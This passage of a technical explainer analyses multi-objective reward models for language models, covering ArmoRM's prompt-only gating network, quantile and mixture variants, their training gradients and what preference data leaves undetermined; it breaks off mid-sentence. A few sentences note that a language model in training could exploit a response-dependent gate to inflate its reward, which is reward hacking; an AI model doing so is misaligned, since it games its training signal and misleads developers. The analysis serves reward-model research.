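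In *DMoERM* (2024), a small frozen network assigns each input to a task category, and a separate reward model for that category scores it. This model contains several experts, each fine-tuned for a different capability. Another network combines the experts' internal representations, because the developers expected the capabilities to be related in ways that final scores would not show. That may well be true, but combining representations leaves no list of weights on named scores to inspect.

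### Weighting distributions instead of single scores

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) introduced the quantile reward model (QRM), which keeps ArmoRM's gate but applies the weights to a predicted distribution of scores for each attribute instead of a single predicted score. The distribution distinguishes a response that would reliably score 0.5 from one that is equally likely to score 0.1 or 0.9.

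Dorka describes each distribution by its quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of grades fall below. For each of ArmoRM's 19 attributes, Dorka fits 19 linear heads on the same kind of frozen backbone, one for each quantile from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, for a total of 361 heads. To keep the computation manageable, Dorka uses at most 60,000 graded examples per attribute.

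Dorka replaces ArmoRM's squared error with a loss that weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For the quantile $\tau$, the loss is $\tau$ times the size of the error when the prediction is below the grade and $1 - \tau$ times the size of the error when it is above. At $\tau = 0.9$, an underestimate adds nine times as much loss as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction moves up until about 90% of the grades lie below it. At $\tau = 0.5$, the two errors have equal weight and the result is the median.

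The gate again takes only the prompt's hidden state, passes it through three hidden layers and a softmax, and outputs one weight $g_m$ per attribute. All 19 quantiles of an attribute share its weight. QRM then combines the attributes one quantile at a time:

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(\tau) = \sum_{m=1}^{19} g_m \, Q_m(\tau)$$

Here is an invented case with two attributes and three quantiles, where annotators mostly label similar responses safe but sometimes unsafe:

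| | 0.25 quantile | 0.5 quantile | 0.75 quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (weight 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Safety (weight 0.6) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Combined | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The combined distribution shows that the response might be unsafe, which the mean of 0.72 does not. Developers can use the distribution to penalise responses with a bad lower tail when training a language model.

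To rank responses, however, QRM normally uses the mean of the combined quantiles. This is the same weighted sum of the attributes' means: 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.67 is also 0.72. Each attribute's mean is an average of 19 linear heads, so it is itself a linear head. For ranking, QRM therefore has exactly ArmoRM's form, with 19 linear scores and a gate, and differs only in how Dorka fits the coefficients and trains the gate. The shape of the distribution doesn't affect the ranking, so any gain in preference accuracy must come from those differences.

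Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but averaging quantiles isn't what statisticians mean by a mixture. Suppose one attribute is certain to be 0.2, another is certain to be 0.8, and each has a weight of 0.5. A true mixture would be 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half, whereas QRM's formula always gives 0.5. That is reasonable for a reward that adds up attributes, but the distribution shows only the uncertainty within each attribute, not conflict between them.

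The formula also treats the attributes as rising and falling together, as if a response at the bottom of its range for helpfulness were also at the bottom for safety. But an overestimate on one attribute often offsets an underestimate on another, so the combined distribution tends to be too wide.

Dorka presents the distributions as a way to capture people's differing values, but the training data only partly supports this interpretation. Neither HelpSteer nor UltraFeedback has several people grading the same response, so the spread mostly reflects different grades for responses with similar backbone features. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about values, but some comes from annotator noise and information missing from the features. For future work, Dorka suggests training on the raw, conflicting labels for the same response, which would better test the interpretation.

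### What the design rules out

The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so it can't adjust them to the response. For a question about cleaning a bathroom, it might reasonably put 0.1 on safety and 0.9 on helpfulness. If one response recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, the safety head can give it a very low score, but that score still has a weight of only 0.1. The response could score 0.8 lower than its rival on safety and would still win if it scored just 0.09 higher on helpfulness. Meta's hand-written rule for Llama 2 handled such cases by using the safety score as the reward whenever it was low enough, whatever the prompt's tag, but a prompt-only gate has no equivalent rule.

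Even when the gate gives safety a high weight on a risky prompt, the trade-off between attributes stays constant whatever the scores. With weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.6 on safety, a safety gain of 0.1 raises the reward as much as a helpfulness gain of 0.3, whether safety rises from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.8 to 0.9. People may well want something closer to a veto, where nothing makes up for a seriously unsafe response.

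A gate could take the response as input too. *PrefMoE* (2026), which evaluates sequences of states and actions rather than text, uses a gate that weights its experts according to each sequence. This is more flexible, but it would be risky in a reward model for language models, because a language model might learn during training to write responses that shift the weights towards whatever it already scores well on. With a prompt-only gate, a response can affect its scores but not the weights.

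The softmax also prevents the gate from reversing the sign of an attribute's weight. Complexity may improve an answer for a specialist and spoil one for a child, but the gate can only lower its weight towards zero, not reward simplicity. If all the $\lambda_i$ are positive, verbosity's effective coefficient can never rise above zero, so a request for a long, detailed essay can reduce the penalty on verbosity but not turn it into a bonus.

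Adding a negated copy of each head would get around this, since the gate could then give weight to either complexity or its opposite. Letting the weights go negative would be simpler. But with either change, a higher safety score could lower the reward even if the other scores stayed the same. Non-negative weights guarantee that this can't happen, though the gate may still give safety far too little weight on a dangerous prompt.

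## How the gate is trained on preference pairs

ArmoRM's heads learn from grades, but nobody has graded how much safety or helpfulness should count on a given prompt, so Wang and colleagues train the gate on preference pairs. For each pair, the gate's weights combine each response's attribute scores into a reward, and training adjusts the gate so that the preferred response gets the higher reward. This needs no attribute grades, so it can also use datasets that record only which response people preferred.

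### The loss and its scale

Wang and colleagues keep the backbone and heads frozen and train only the gate and one extra number, $\beta$. For a preferred response with reward $R_c$ and a rejected one with reward $R_r$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_c - R_r)}}$$

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, except that $\beta$ multiplies the difference in reward. ArmoRM needs the multiplier because its rewards lie close together. When Nadaf scored RewardBench pairs with the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 heads, without the gate, the two responses' scores differed by about 0.02 on pairs that test correctness and 0.10 on pairs that test safety. Without $\beta$, a difference of 0.10 would give only a 52% predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, so the loss would stay high even if the model ranked every pair correctly. Wang and colleagues start $\beta$ at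 100, so a difference of 0.02 gives a probability of 88%. Multiplying by $\beta$ doesn't change which response scores higher.

Although $\beta$ is trainable, it probably stays near 100. The optimiser, AdamW, changes a parameter by no more than roughly the learning rate at each step. The learning rate starts at 0.001 and falls along a cosine curve over 10,000 steps, so $\beta$ can move by about 5 at most. Unless $\beta$ has its own learning rate, the scale is nearly fixed, so the gate can make its predictions more or less confident only by changing the weights.

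Each step uses 1,024 pairs, and the whole run takes under ten minutes on a single NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. The run is quick because Wang and colleagues save the backbone's features beforehand, as they do for the heads. For each pair, the gate needs only the 4,096 numbers for the prompt and the 19 differences between the two responses' scores.

Dorka trained QRM's gate on the same datasets for three passes, with a learning rate of 0.0003. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trained two gates for five attributes, one on only 40,000 pairs and the other on 80,000. The model with the gate trained on 80,000 pairs matched ArmoRM's average on RewardBench, so a small gate may not need a million pairs, although that model's backbone was also trained differently.

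### Where the pairs come from

ArmoRM's gate learns from ten datasets, which contain 1,004,400 preference pairs in total, according to *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Training runs for 10,000 steps, or about ten passes through the data.

| Dataset | Pairs | Share | Heads trained on the same or a related dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,000 | 34% | five UltraFeedback heads |
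| Prometheus2-Preference-Collection | 200,000 | 20% | Prometheus score |
| HH-RLHF | 157,000 | 16% | none |
| SHP | 93,000 | 9% | none |
| PRM-Phase-2 | 80,000 | 8% | none |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | 5% | five code heads |
| HelpSteer | 37,000 | 4% | five HelpSteer heads |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | 30,000 | 3% | BeaverTails safety |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | 1% | overall quality |
| Argilla-Math-Preferences | 2,400 | 0.2% | UltraFeedback's instruction-following |

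Two of these datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, include offensive content to teach models which responses are safe. Together they make up 19% of the pairs, but the share of risky prompts is smaller because HH-RLHF also covers ordinary helpfulness.

Some of the preference labels come from the same grades used to train the heads. In UltraFeedback's pairs, for example, the preferred response is the one GPT-4 graded higher, either overall or on average across the other four attributes, and ArmoRM's UltraFeedback heads learned to predict these grades. The gate can therefore rank many of these pairs correctly by detecting an UltraFeedback prompt and putting most of its weight on the UltraFeedback heads. Those weights would reflect how the developers combined GPT-4's grades rather than what people want from a response.

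Wang and colleagues train the gate on pairs converted from grades, even though they criticise this conversion and avoid it for the heads. The pairs don't record how far apart the grades were.

### How one pair changes the weights

Training changes the gate's parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest. To see what this does to the weights, let $d_i$ be the preferred response's lead on attribute $i$, which is its corrected score minus the rejected response's. The lead is negative if the rejected response scores higher. The difference in reward is the weighted average of the leads:

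$$R_c - R_r = \sum_i w_i d_i = w \cdot d$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the choice people made. Increasing the difference in reward reduces the loss at the rate

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial (w \cdot d)} = \beta (1 - p)$$

The gate controls the weights through its outputs $z_1, \dots, z_{19}$ and the softmax. Raising $z_j$ increases $w_j$ at the rate $w_j(1 - w_j)$ and reduces every other weight $w_i$ at the rate $w_i w_j$. Adding up the effects on the weighted average gives

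$$\frac{\partial (w \cdot d)}{\partial z_j} = w_j d_j - w_j \sum_i w_i d_i = w_j (d_j - w \cdot d)$$

Multiplying the two rates gives the direction in which training pushes each output:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \beta (1 - p)\, w_j\, (d_j - w \cdot d)$$

The factor $\beta(1-p)$ is the same for every attribute and is large when the model gave a higher probability to the response people didn't choose. The last factor sets the direction, so an attribute's output rises if the attribute separates the pair better than the current weighted average does, and falls if it does worse. Dividing the outputs by 10 before the softmax, as ArmoRM's gate does by default, makes all these gradients ten times smaller.

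Take the earlier example, in which response A complies with a risky request and response B is more limited but much safer. Suppose people preferred B, and the gate's current weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The example uses a $\beta$ of 10 because its invented scores are much further apart than ArmoRM's usually are. The weighted average of B's leads is −0.12 − 0.06 + 0.14 = −0.04, so A currently wins. The model gives people's actual choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.4})$, or 40%, and the common factor is 10 × 0.60 = 6.0. If the outputs move by exactly the amounts in the formula, the result is:

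| Attribute | Old weight | B's lead | Lead minus average | Change in output | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.62 | 0.21 |
| Correctness | 0.40 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.26 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.20 | +0.70 | +0.74 | +0.89 | 0.48 |

B now leads by 0.23, and the probability of the correct choice rises from 40% to 91%. A second step would raise safety's output by only 0.21, because the model already assigns a high probability to people choosing B.

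An attribute can gain weight without favouring the preferred response. If A and B had tied on a fourth attribute that had a little weight, its output would have risen in the first step, because a lead of 0 is above the average of −0.04. It would have fallen in the second step, because the average was then 0.23. An attribute that gives the preferred response a lead of 0.1 likewise loses weight once the average lead exceeds 0.1.

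The formula also covers attributes whose scores are just noise. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves, for fixed weights, that if an attribute does not score preferred responses higher than rejected ones, its weight receives almost no push, so it stays near zero if it starts there. The proof, in the longer version of the paper (2025), relies on the noisy leads averaging out over many pairs. Li and colleagues add that a partly noisy attribute receives a weaker push than a clean one.

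A softmax gate with 19 nearly equal outputs starts by giving each attribute about 5% of the weight, so training has to lower the weight of any useless attribute. It does so when the other attributes already rank most pairs correctly, because the useless attribute's average lead of zero is then below the weighted average. But the gradient is proportional to the attribute's weight $w_j$, so it shrinks as the weight does, and a short training run may leave a useless attribute with some weight.

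### From one pair to many prompts

If the gate were trained only on the pair in the example, it would learn to put nearly all the weight on safety, because the loss on any single pair is lowest when all the weight is on the attribute with the largest lead. Other pairs with similar prompts prevent this, because other attributes have larger leads on those pairs.

Suppose half the pairs on some kind of prompt look like the one above. In the other half, both answers are harmless, and the preferred one scores 0.25 higher on both helpfulness and correctness but 0.2 lower on safety because the safety head is noisy. If helpfulness and correctness split the remaining weight equally, any safety weight between about 0.25 and 0.55 ranks both kinds of pair correctly. With $\beta$ at 10, the loss is lowest at a safety weight of about 0.42.

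The best safety weight depends on the mix of data as well as on what people prefer. If pairs of harmless answers are twice as common as the others, it falls to 0.35. If they are ten times as common, it falls to 0.16, and the riskier response again scores higher in the first kind of pair. The gate then misranks some pairs it could rank correctly, because widening the margin on pairs it already ranks correctly still lowers the loss, and there are ten times as many of those. A larger $\beta$ would fix this by making the extra margin reduce the loss very little, but ArmoRM's $\beta$ can change only slightly.

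In statistical terms, ArmoRM's second stage is a logistic regression whose coefficients depend on the prompt:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \sum_i w_i(x)\, d_i$$

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani described this kind of model in 1993 as a varying-coefficient model, a regression in which each coefficient is a smooth function of another variable. For instance, the effect of a drug's dose might change gradually with the patient's age. Smoothness matters because there are rarely enough patients of exactly one age to estimate the effect at that age, so the model also uses data from patients who are slightly older or younger.

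Training the gate is a harder version of the same problem. A single pair gives one piece of evidence about 19 weights, so training has to pool evidence across prompts. The further variable is a hidden state of 4,096 numbers rather than a single number such as age, and which prompts count as neighbours depends on the backbone and the gate's learned layers.

The gate's last layer shows how evidence spreads. Let $h(x)$ be the 1,024 numbers that reach this layer for prompt $x$. If a pair pushes output $z_j$ by some amount, a plain gradient step on the last layer changes the same output on another prompt $x'$ in proportion to

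$$h(x) \cdot h(x') + 1$$

The ReLU makes every entry of $h$ zero or positive, so this quantity is always positive. When a training pair raises safety's output on a harmful request, its update to the last layer therefore raises that output on maths problems too, though by less if the two prompts activate different units. The earlier layers can learn to separate the prompts, and maths pairs can lower safety's output again. But where no training pair counteracts the increase, the weight is partly a side effect of training on other prompts.

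### What the loss leaves undetermined

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that only the gap between two rewards matters in Bradley-Terry reward models. Training therefore doesn't fix the overall level of rewards for each prompt, and a gate gives that level more room to vary. ArmoRM's heads score responses to different prompts on a common scale, but the gate then averages those scores with weights that depend on the prompt. If the gate puts most of the weight on safety for one prompt, and nearly all harmless responses have high safety scores, then nearly every harmless response to that prompt gets a high reward. Training doesn't correct this because no training pair compares responses to different prompts.

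The preference pairs also don't determine how weight is split between two heads that give the same lead on every pair, because only the sum of their weights affects the loss. Weights of 0.3 and 0.1 fit the data as well as 0.1 and 0.3. Training doesn't even them out, because the gradient on each of the gate's outputs is proportional to that output's current weight. While both weights are rising, the gap between them widens, so the final split depends partly on the gate's random starting parameters.

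How a gate splits weight between heads can matter later, when the heads disagree. Suppose that on risky prompts in the training data, refusals beat harmful answers by 0.7 on both safety and honesty. One gate could put 0.6 on safety and another 0.6 on honesty, and both would have the same loss, so the training data wouldn't favour either. The difference could show up when the model compares candid, accurate harmful instructions with a refusal that falsely claims not to know the answer. The honesty head favours the instructions, so a model with the second gate may rank them first.

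When several heads score the chosen response above the rejected one, but one head consistently does so by a larger amount, shifting weight to that head widens the margin and lowers the loss, because the weights must sum to 1. A head can therefore gain weight because its scores are more spread out, even if it ranks the pairs no better than the others.

If the two responses in every training pair score the same on an attribute, its weight cannot change which response wins. It still shrinks the margin, because it takes weight from the other attributes. With fixed weights, a larger $\beta$ can make up for this exactly, so the attribute could have almost any weight. A gate can vary the weight from prompt to prompt, and so adjust how confident the model is. On prompts where people's choices are hard to predict, giving this attribute more weight brings the rewards closer together and avoids confident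 mistakes. Only the variation between prompts is informative, since a larger $\beta$ can offset a weight that is higher on every prompt.

ArmoRM's verbosity correction cancels the verbosity attribute's score, so the weight the gate gives that attribute doesn't measure how much people care about length.

An attribute may also fail to distinguish the two responses in a pair on just one kind of prompt. If the two solutions in every maths pair were equally safe, the pairs would not show how to weigh safety against correctness in maths. The gate would still produce a safety weight for maths prompts, and that weight would affect rankings once a language model wrote solutions with different safety scores.

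A condition from statistics rules these cases out for fixed weights. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* assumes a version of it in a theorem about its own model: the differences between preferred and rejected responses must vary in every direction of the feature space, meaning that their second-moment matrix must be positive definite. For a gate, the 19 score differences would have to vary in every direction on each kind of prompt. The verbosity score fails this condition. Heads as similar as HelpSteer's helpfulness and correctness barely meet it, so the data may determine their combined weight well but their individual weights poorly.

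Training the gate takes under ten minutes, so a developer could train 20 gates from different random starting points in an afternoon and see which weights stay the same. If safety's weight on a prompt ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across equally accurate gates, no single gate's weight would be good evidence about priorities. Wang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

### Recognising a dataset instead of a risk

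The gate should give safety more weight when a prompt is risky, but in its training data a prompt's risk is correlated with its style. Most of the pairs chosen to teach safety come from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and each dataset has its own style. HH-RLHF, for example, consists of crowd workers' chats with an early AI assistant, which look quite different from a coding task or a step-by-step maths solution. A gate that gives safety more weight whenever a prompt looks like those chats could do about as well on the training pairs as one that detects risk.

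The two gates would differ on new prompts. Safety might get little weight when a request for help with fraud is written as a polite office email. It might get a lot when a harmless question is written in the style of a crowd worker testing the assistant, and a cautious non-answer could then score higher than a useful reply.

The choice of heads makes the gate more likely to learn this shortcut. About two thirds of the gate's pairs come from datasets that also trained some of the heads, or from close relatives of those datasets. For example, the paper cites the same work for PKU-SafeRLHF and for BeaverTails, the only source of the safety head's grades. The safety head probably predicts preferences unusually well on PKU-SafeRLHF, because the two datasets have similar responses and a similar idea of safety. By the gradient formula, a head that separates pairs well gains weight, so the gate may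 learn to match each dataset with the heads that separate its pairs well. Safety's weight would then rise on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts partly because the safety head works well on that dataset.

The gate will not necessarily learn this shortcut. The backbone's hidden state probably reveals a prompt's subject at least as clearly as its source, and a gate that relied on the subject would also fit the training pairs. The safety datasets also contain varied requests, which makes a single stylistic cue less reliable.

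Wang and colleagues report no test that would tell the two explanations apart, and neither does Dorka, whose gate was trained on the same ten datasets. *ENCORE* includes a gate trained only on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, with ten safety rules as its attributes. That gate can't show which explanation is right, because it never had to distinguish safety data from other data. Benchmark accuracy wouldn't show this either if the benchmark's risky prompts resemble the training data.

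One direct test would be to remove PKU-SafeRLHF from the training data and check whether the weight on safety still rises for that dataset's prompts. Another would be to rewrite harmful requests in the style of UltraFeedback and harmless ones in the style of HH-RLHF, keeping the content the same. If the weights followed the style, the gate would be setting them by which dataset a prompt resembles.

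### Rankings without priorities

Even a gate that detects risk perfectly won't necessarily give safety the most weight, because the loss depends on the weights only through the difference in reward. If people had preferred A in the worked example, the same formula would have raised the gate's output for helpfulness by 0.42 and for correctness by 0.18, and lowered its output for safety by 0.59.

Wang and colleagues designed the gate with the aim of giving safety a large weight on risky prompts, but the training objective does not require this. Any weights can satisfy the objective if they rank the pairs correctly and with enough confidence. A developer could enforce the aim by labeling some prompts as risky and adding a penalty whenever safety's weight on them fell below a threshold. Someone would then have to decide which prompts count as risky and how much weight is enough, much as Meta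 did when it wrote its rule for Llama 2 by hand.

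## Other ways to let the context set the weights

ArmoRM's gate takes only the prompt as input, weights 19 labelled attribute scores and learns from preference pairs. Other methods make different choices. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) learns the scores themselves from preference pairs, without attribute labels. In *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), the gate takes both the prompt and the response as input. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a small model to pick a few rules from a long list instead of weighting them all. In STEP-GRM, described in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the criteria itself.

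| Design | Input that sets the weights | What it weights or selects | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | prompt | 19 labelled attribute scores | preference pairs |
| MiCRo | prompt and stated context | 5 or 10 unlabelled scores | preference pairs, a few hundred of them with context |
| AdaJudge | prompt and response | three summaries of the text | preference pairs |
| Data-adaptive rules | prompt and both responses | 5 of 100 written rules | a larger model's ratings on every rule |
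| STEP-GRM | prompt and both responses | criteria it writes itself | a larger model's written evaluations and preference labels |

### Learning the scores and the gate together

MiCRo has a frozen backbone with 3 billion parameters, several linear heads and a gate with one hidden layer of 128 units. The heads have no names. Shen and colleagues assume that preference pairs come from several groups of people who want different things, and that the groups' shares depend on the prompt. Each head learns one group's reward $r_k$, and the gate learns the shares $f_k(x)$. For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the loss is

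$$L_{\text{mix}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_c) - r_k(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model.

ArmoRM averages the heads' scores and then turns the result into a probability, whereas MiCRo turns each head's score difference between two responses into a probability and then averages the probabilities. Suppose two heads have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the first scores a response 2 points above the alternative while the second scores it 6 points below. Averaging the scores gives 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.4, or a 40% chance that people prefer the response. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.002, or 62%. In MiCRo, a head can't change the final probability by more than its weight, however extreme its scores.

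The drawback is that an average of probabilities may not match any single reward. Take three heads with equal weights and these invented scores:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Head 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The mixture gives A a 53% chance of beating B, B a 53% chance of beating C, and C a 53% chance of beating A. Giving each response a single reward could not produce this cycle. The cycle doesn't matter for judging pairs, but reinforcement learning needs one reward per response. A developer would have to use a weighted sum of the scores, which isn't what the loss trained.

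The loss also makes the heads compete. Let $p_k$ be the probability that head $k$ gives to people's actual choice. By Bayes' rule, the probability that group $k$ made that choice is

$$\gamma_k = \frac{f_k\, p_k}{\sum_j f_j\, p_j}$$

Training pushes the gate's output for head $k$ by $\gamma_k - f_k$, so a head gains weight on a prompt when it predicts the choice better than the mixture does. Training also pushes the head's own lead by $\gamma_k(1-p_k)$, so the heads that already do relatively well on a pair learn most from it. Jacobs and colleagues wanted this competition in 1991 because it leads experts to specialise. It also creates the problem that Shazeer and colleagues later ran into, in which a few favoured experts get most of the training.

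To stop one head from taking over, Shen and colleagues add a penalty towards equal weights:

$$L = L_{\text{mix}} + 0.5 \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x) \log f_k(x)$$

The sum is 0 when one head has all the weight and falls to $-\log K$ when all the weights are equal, so the penalty pushes the weights strongly toward equality. Suppose that on some kind of prompt, one of ten heads always gives the actual choice a probability of 1 and the other nine always give it 0.5. The loss without the penalty is lowest when the first head has all the weight, but with the penalty the best weight for that head is only about 0.33. Fairly even weights in MiCRo's first stage are therefore not evidence that the heads are equally useful.

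Shen and colleagues also prove that a single Bradley-Terry model has a minimum error when groups of people disagree. This error grows with the spread between the groups' preferences and with the size of the smallest group. The proof relies only on the model giving one probability per pair. MiCRo's mixture also does this, so the same minimum error applies to it. To do better, a model needs information about who is judging or what they want, and the prompt alone may not provide it.

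### A dataset in which the criterion decides

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces RPR ("reasonable preference reversal"), a dataset for testing whether reward models use context. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its more than 20,000 examples, each with a prompt, two responses and a criterion that decides between them. The examples come in pairs that share a prompt and responses but have criteria favoring different responses.

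In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The first is labeled better if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the second if it is economic impact on the food industry. People who checked 100 examples agreed with 97% of the labels.

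A model that ignores the criterion can get only half of these examples right. Without the criterion, all nine models that Pitis and colleagues tested scored between 49% and 52%. With it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90%, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model that they fine-tuned partly on RPR scored 98.5%. A second version of the dataset replaces the criterion with a description of the user's situation, such as a student preparing for a business competition. This version is harder because the model has to infer what the user would value. GPT-4 Turbo scored 75% on it, and the fine-tuned model scored 96%.

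The fine-tuned model takes the criterion as ordinary text along with the prompt, and its backbone processes both without a gate. This is the simplest alternative to a gate, and it can handle criteria that nobody listed in advance. But it doesn't produce a list of weights, so an inspector can't see whether the criterion had any influence.

Context sometimes has little effect on a model's ratings. Pitis and colleagues took pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users had picked the better of two responses, and added an instruction to rate bad responses higher. A model that followed the instruction would rarely agree with the users. GPT-4 Turbo still agreed 39% of the time, the fine-tuned model 52%, and UltraRM, an older reward model, 72%.

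In the same work, Pitis and colleagues show that a reward model's error is at most the sum of two parts, one from misjudging the responses in a known context and one from guessing the wrong context. On ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs, their fine-tuned model was 77.2% accurate with no context. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, accuracy rose only to 78.1%. It rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which response the user had picked, but that figure is too high because a context written with the answer in view can reveal the answer. The small gain from guessing still suggests that a gate given only the prompt may often lack the information it needs.

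### Retraining the gate on stated context

MiCRo's second stage gives the gate this information. Shen and colleagues freeze the heads, put the context in front of the prompt and retrain the gate on 50 preference pairs per attribute. They use the Hedge algorithm, a general method for combining experts that shifts weight away from those with high losses. For each pair, it calculates a target weight for every head:

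$$w_k = \frac{f_k\, e^{-L_k/\tau}}{\sum_j f_j\, e^{-L_j/\tau}}, \qquad L_k = -\log p_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the gate's current weight and $p_k$ is again the probability that head $k$ gives to the actual choice. The constant $\tau$ controls how far one pair can move the weights. The gate then learns to output the targets from the prompt and context.

Since $e^{-L_k/\tau}$ equals $p_k^{1/\tau}$, the update multiplies each weight by a power of the head's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here is an invented case with three heads:

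| Head | Current weight | Probability given to the actual choice | Target with τ = 1 | Target with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

With $\tau$ at 1, the update is Bayes' rule, and the targets are the $\gamma_k$ from the first stage. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the third head gets nearly all the weight after a single pair.

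Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ much lower still, at 0.001 for HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 for RPR. At 0.001, a head that gives the actual choice a probability of 0.90 gets about 70,000 times the multiplier of a head that gives it 0.89. Each pair therefore trains the gate to put almost all the weight on whichever head gave the actual choice the highest probability. Over many pairs with similar contexts, the gate's weights reflect how often each head gave the highest probability. A head that was right every time would get almost no weight if another head always gave the actual choice a slightly higher probability.

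To test the gate, Shen and colleagues formed pairs from the grades for each attribute. The context was a description of the attribute for HelpSteer2 and each pair's own criterion for RPR. They trained the heads on the same two datasets they tested on. The last two rows below come from averaging their results for individual heads:

| Model | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry score | 76.3% | 65.9% |
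| Several heads, fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo, gate retrained with context | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| ArmoRM | 71.1% | 84.0% |
| MiCRo's best single head, used for every attribute | 77.4% | 77.1% |
| MiCRo's best head for each attribute | 81.1% | 92.1% |

Stated context helps, but on HelpSteer2 the gate beats the best single head by only one point. On RPR the margin is five points, but the gate still falls ten points short of what a perfect choice of heads would achieve. The heads have learned useful distinctions, but the gate hasn't fully learned when to use each head. More examples help slowly, raising accuracy on creativity from 62.8% with 50 examples per attribute to 66.7% with 150. The best single head scored 90.3% on creativity.

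The comparison with ArmoRM is uneven, because ArmoRM has a larger backbone and Shen and colleagues didn't train it on these datasets.

The gain also shrinks when the heads learn from other data. With heads trained on a large general collection of preference pairs, MiCRo reached 81.1% on RPR and a single Bradley-Terry score reached 80.0%, so the gate added only about a point. A single score couldn't reach 80% on the full RPR dataset without using the criterion. Either this baseline benefited from the criterion in its prompt, or the nine-attribute selection that Shen and colleagues tested is less balanced than the full dataset.

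Unlike ArmoRM, MiCRo doesn't need attribute grades and can learn preferences that nobody thought to grade, but its heads don't come labelled with the attributes they score. One head ranked every clarity pair in RPR correctly but only 33% of the creativity pairs, while another got 90% on creativity and 28% on clarity. Shen and colleagues had to test the heads on labelled pairs to find this out, so interpreting the weights still requires some labels. They also warn that an unlabelled head may capture a harmful preference, and suggest testing each head on safety datasets and switching off any that tends to score the rejected responses highly.

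Users can also show what they want instead of describing it. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model that has no gate and takes example preference pairs as part of its input. On RM-Bench, a standard benchmark that tests whether reward models can tell good content from attractive style, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. Without any examples, ArmoRM scored 67.7% and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2%, so even with 64 examples the new model was only slightly more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model on this benchmark.

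The examples make the model much easier to steer. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, so that they favoured more harmful or dishonest responses, the model followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time. ArmoRM's gate can't penalise safety in this way because its weights are never negative.

### Letting the gate take the response as input

AdaJudge instead addresses how to condense the hidden states of all the tokens before scoring the response. ArmoRM uses only the last token's state. AdaJudge makes three summaries: the last token's state, the average over the response, and a weighted average that can pick out a few important tokens. A small network turns each summary into a score. The gate takes all three summaries, plus an average over the prompt, and outputs three weights that sum to 1.

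The reasoning is that evidence of a response's quality appears in different places for different tasks. A wrong final answer appears at the end of a maths solution, while an offensive remark can appear anywhere. The prompt gives some idea of where to look, but the response may show the location more directly.

Because the gate's input includes the response, two responses to the same prompt can get different weights. For two responses with weights $\pi_k$ and $\pi_k'$ and scores $s_k$ and $s_k'$, the difference in reward splits into two parts:

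$$\sum_k \pi_k s_k - \sum_k \pi_k' s_k' = \sum_k \frac{\pi_k + \pi_k'}{2}\,(s_k - s_k') + \sum_k (\pi_k - \pi_k')\,\frac{s_k + s_k'}{2}$$

The first part comes from differences in the scores, as in ArmoRM, and the second comes only from differences in the weights. Suppose two responses both score 0.9 on one summary and 0.3 on another. If the first response gets weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its reward is 0.78. If the second gets weights of 0.4 and 0.6, its reward is only 0.54, even though its scores are the same. A language model could exploit this in training, as it could with any gate that takes the response as input.

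Miao and colleagues tested the gate by replacing it with a single summary and keeping the rest of the model the same, including some extra layers that refine the hidden states first. With a backbone of 4 billion parameters, the results were:

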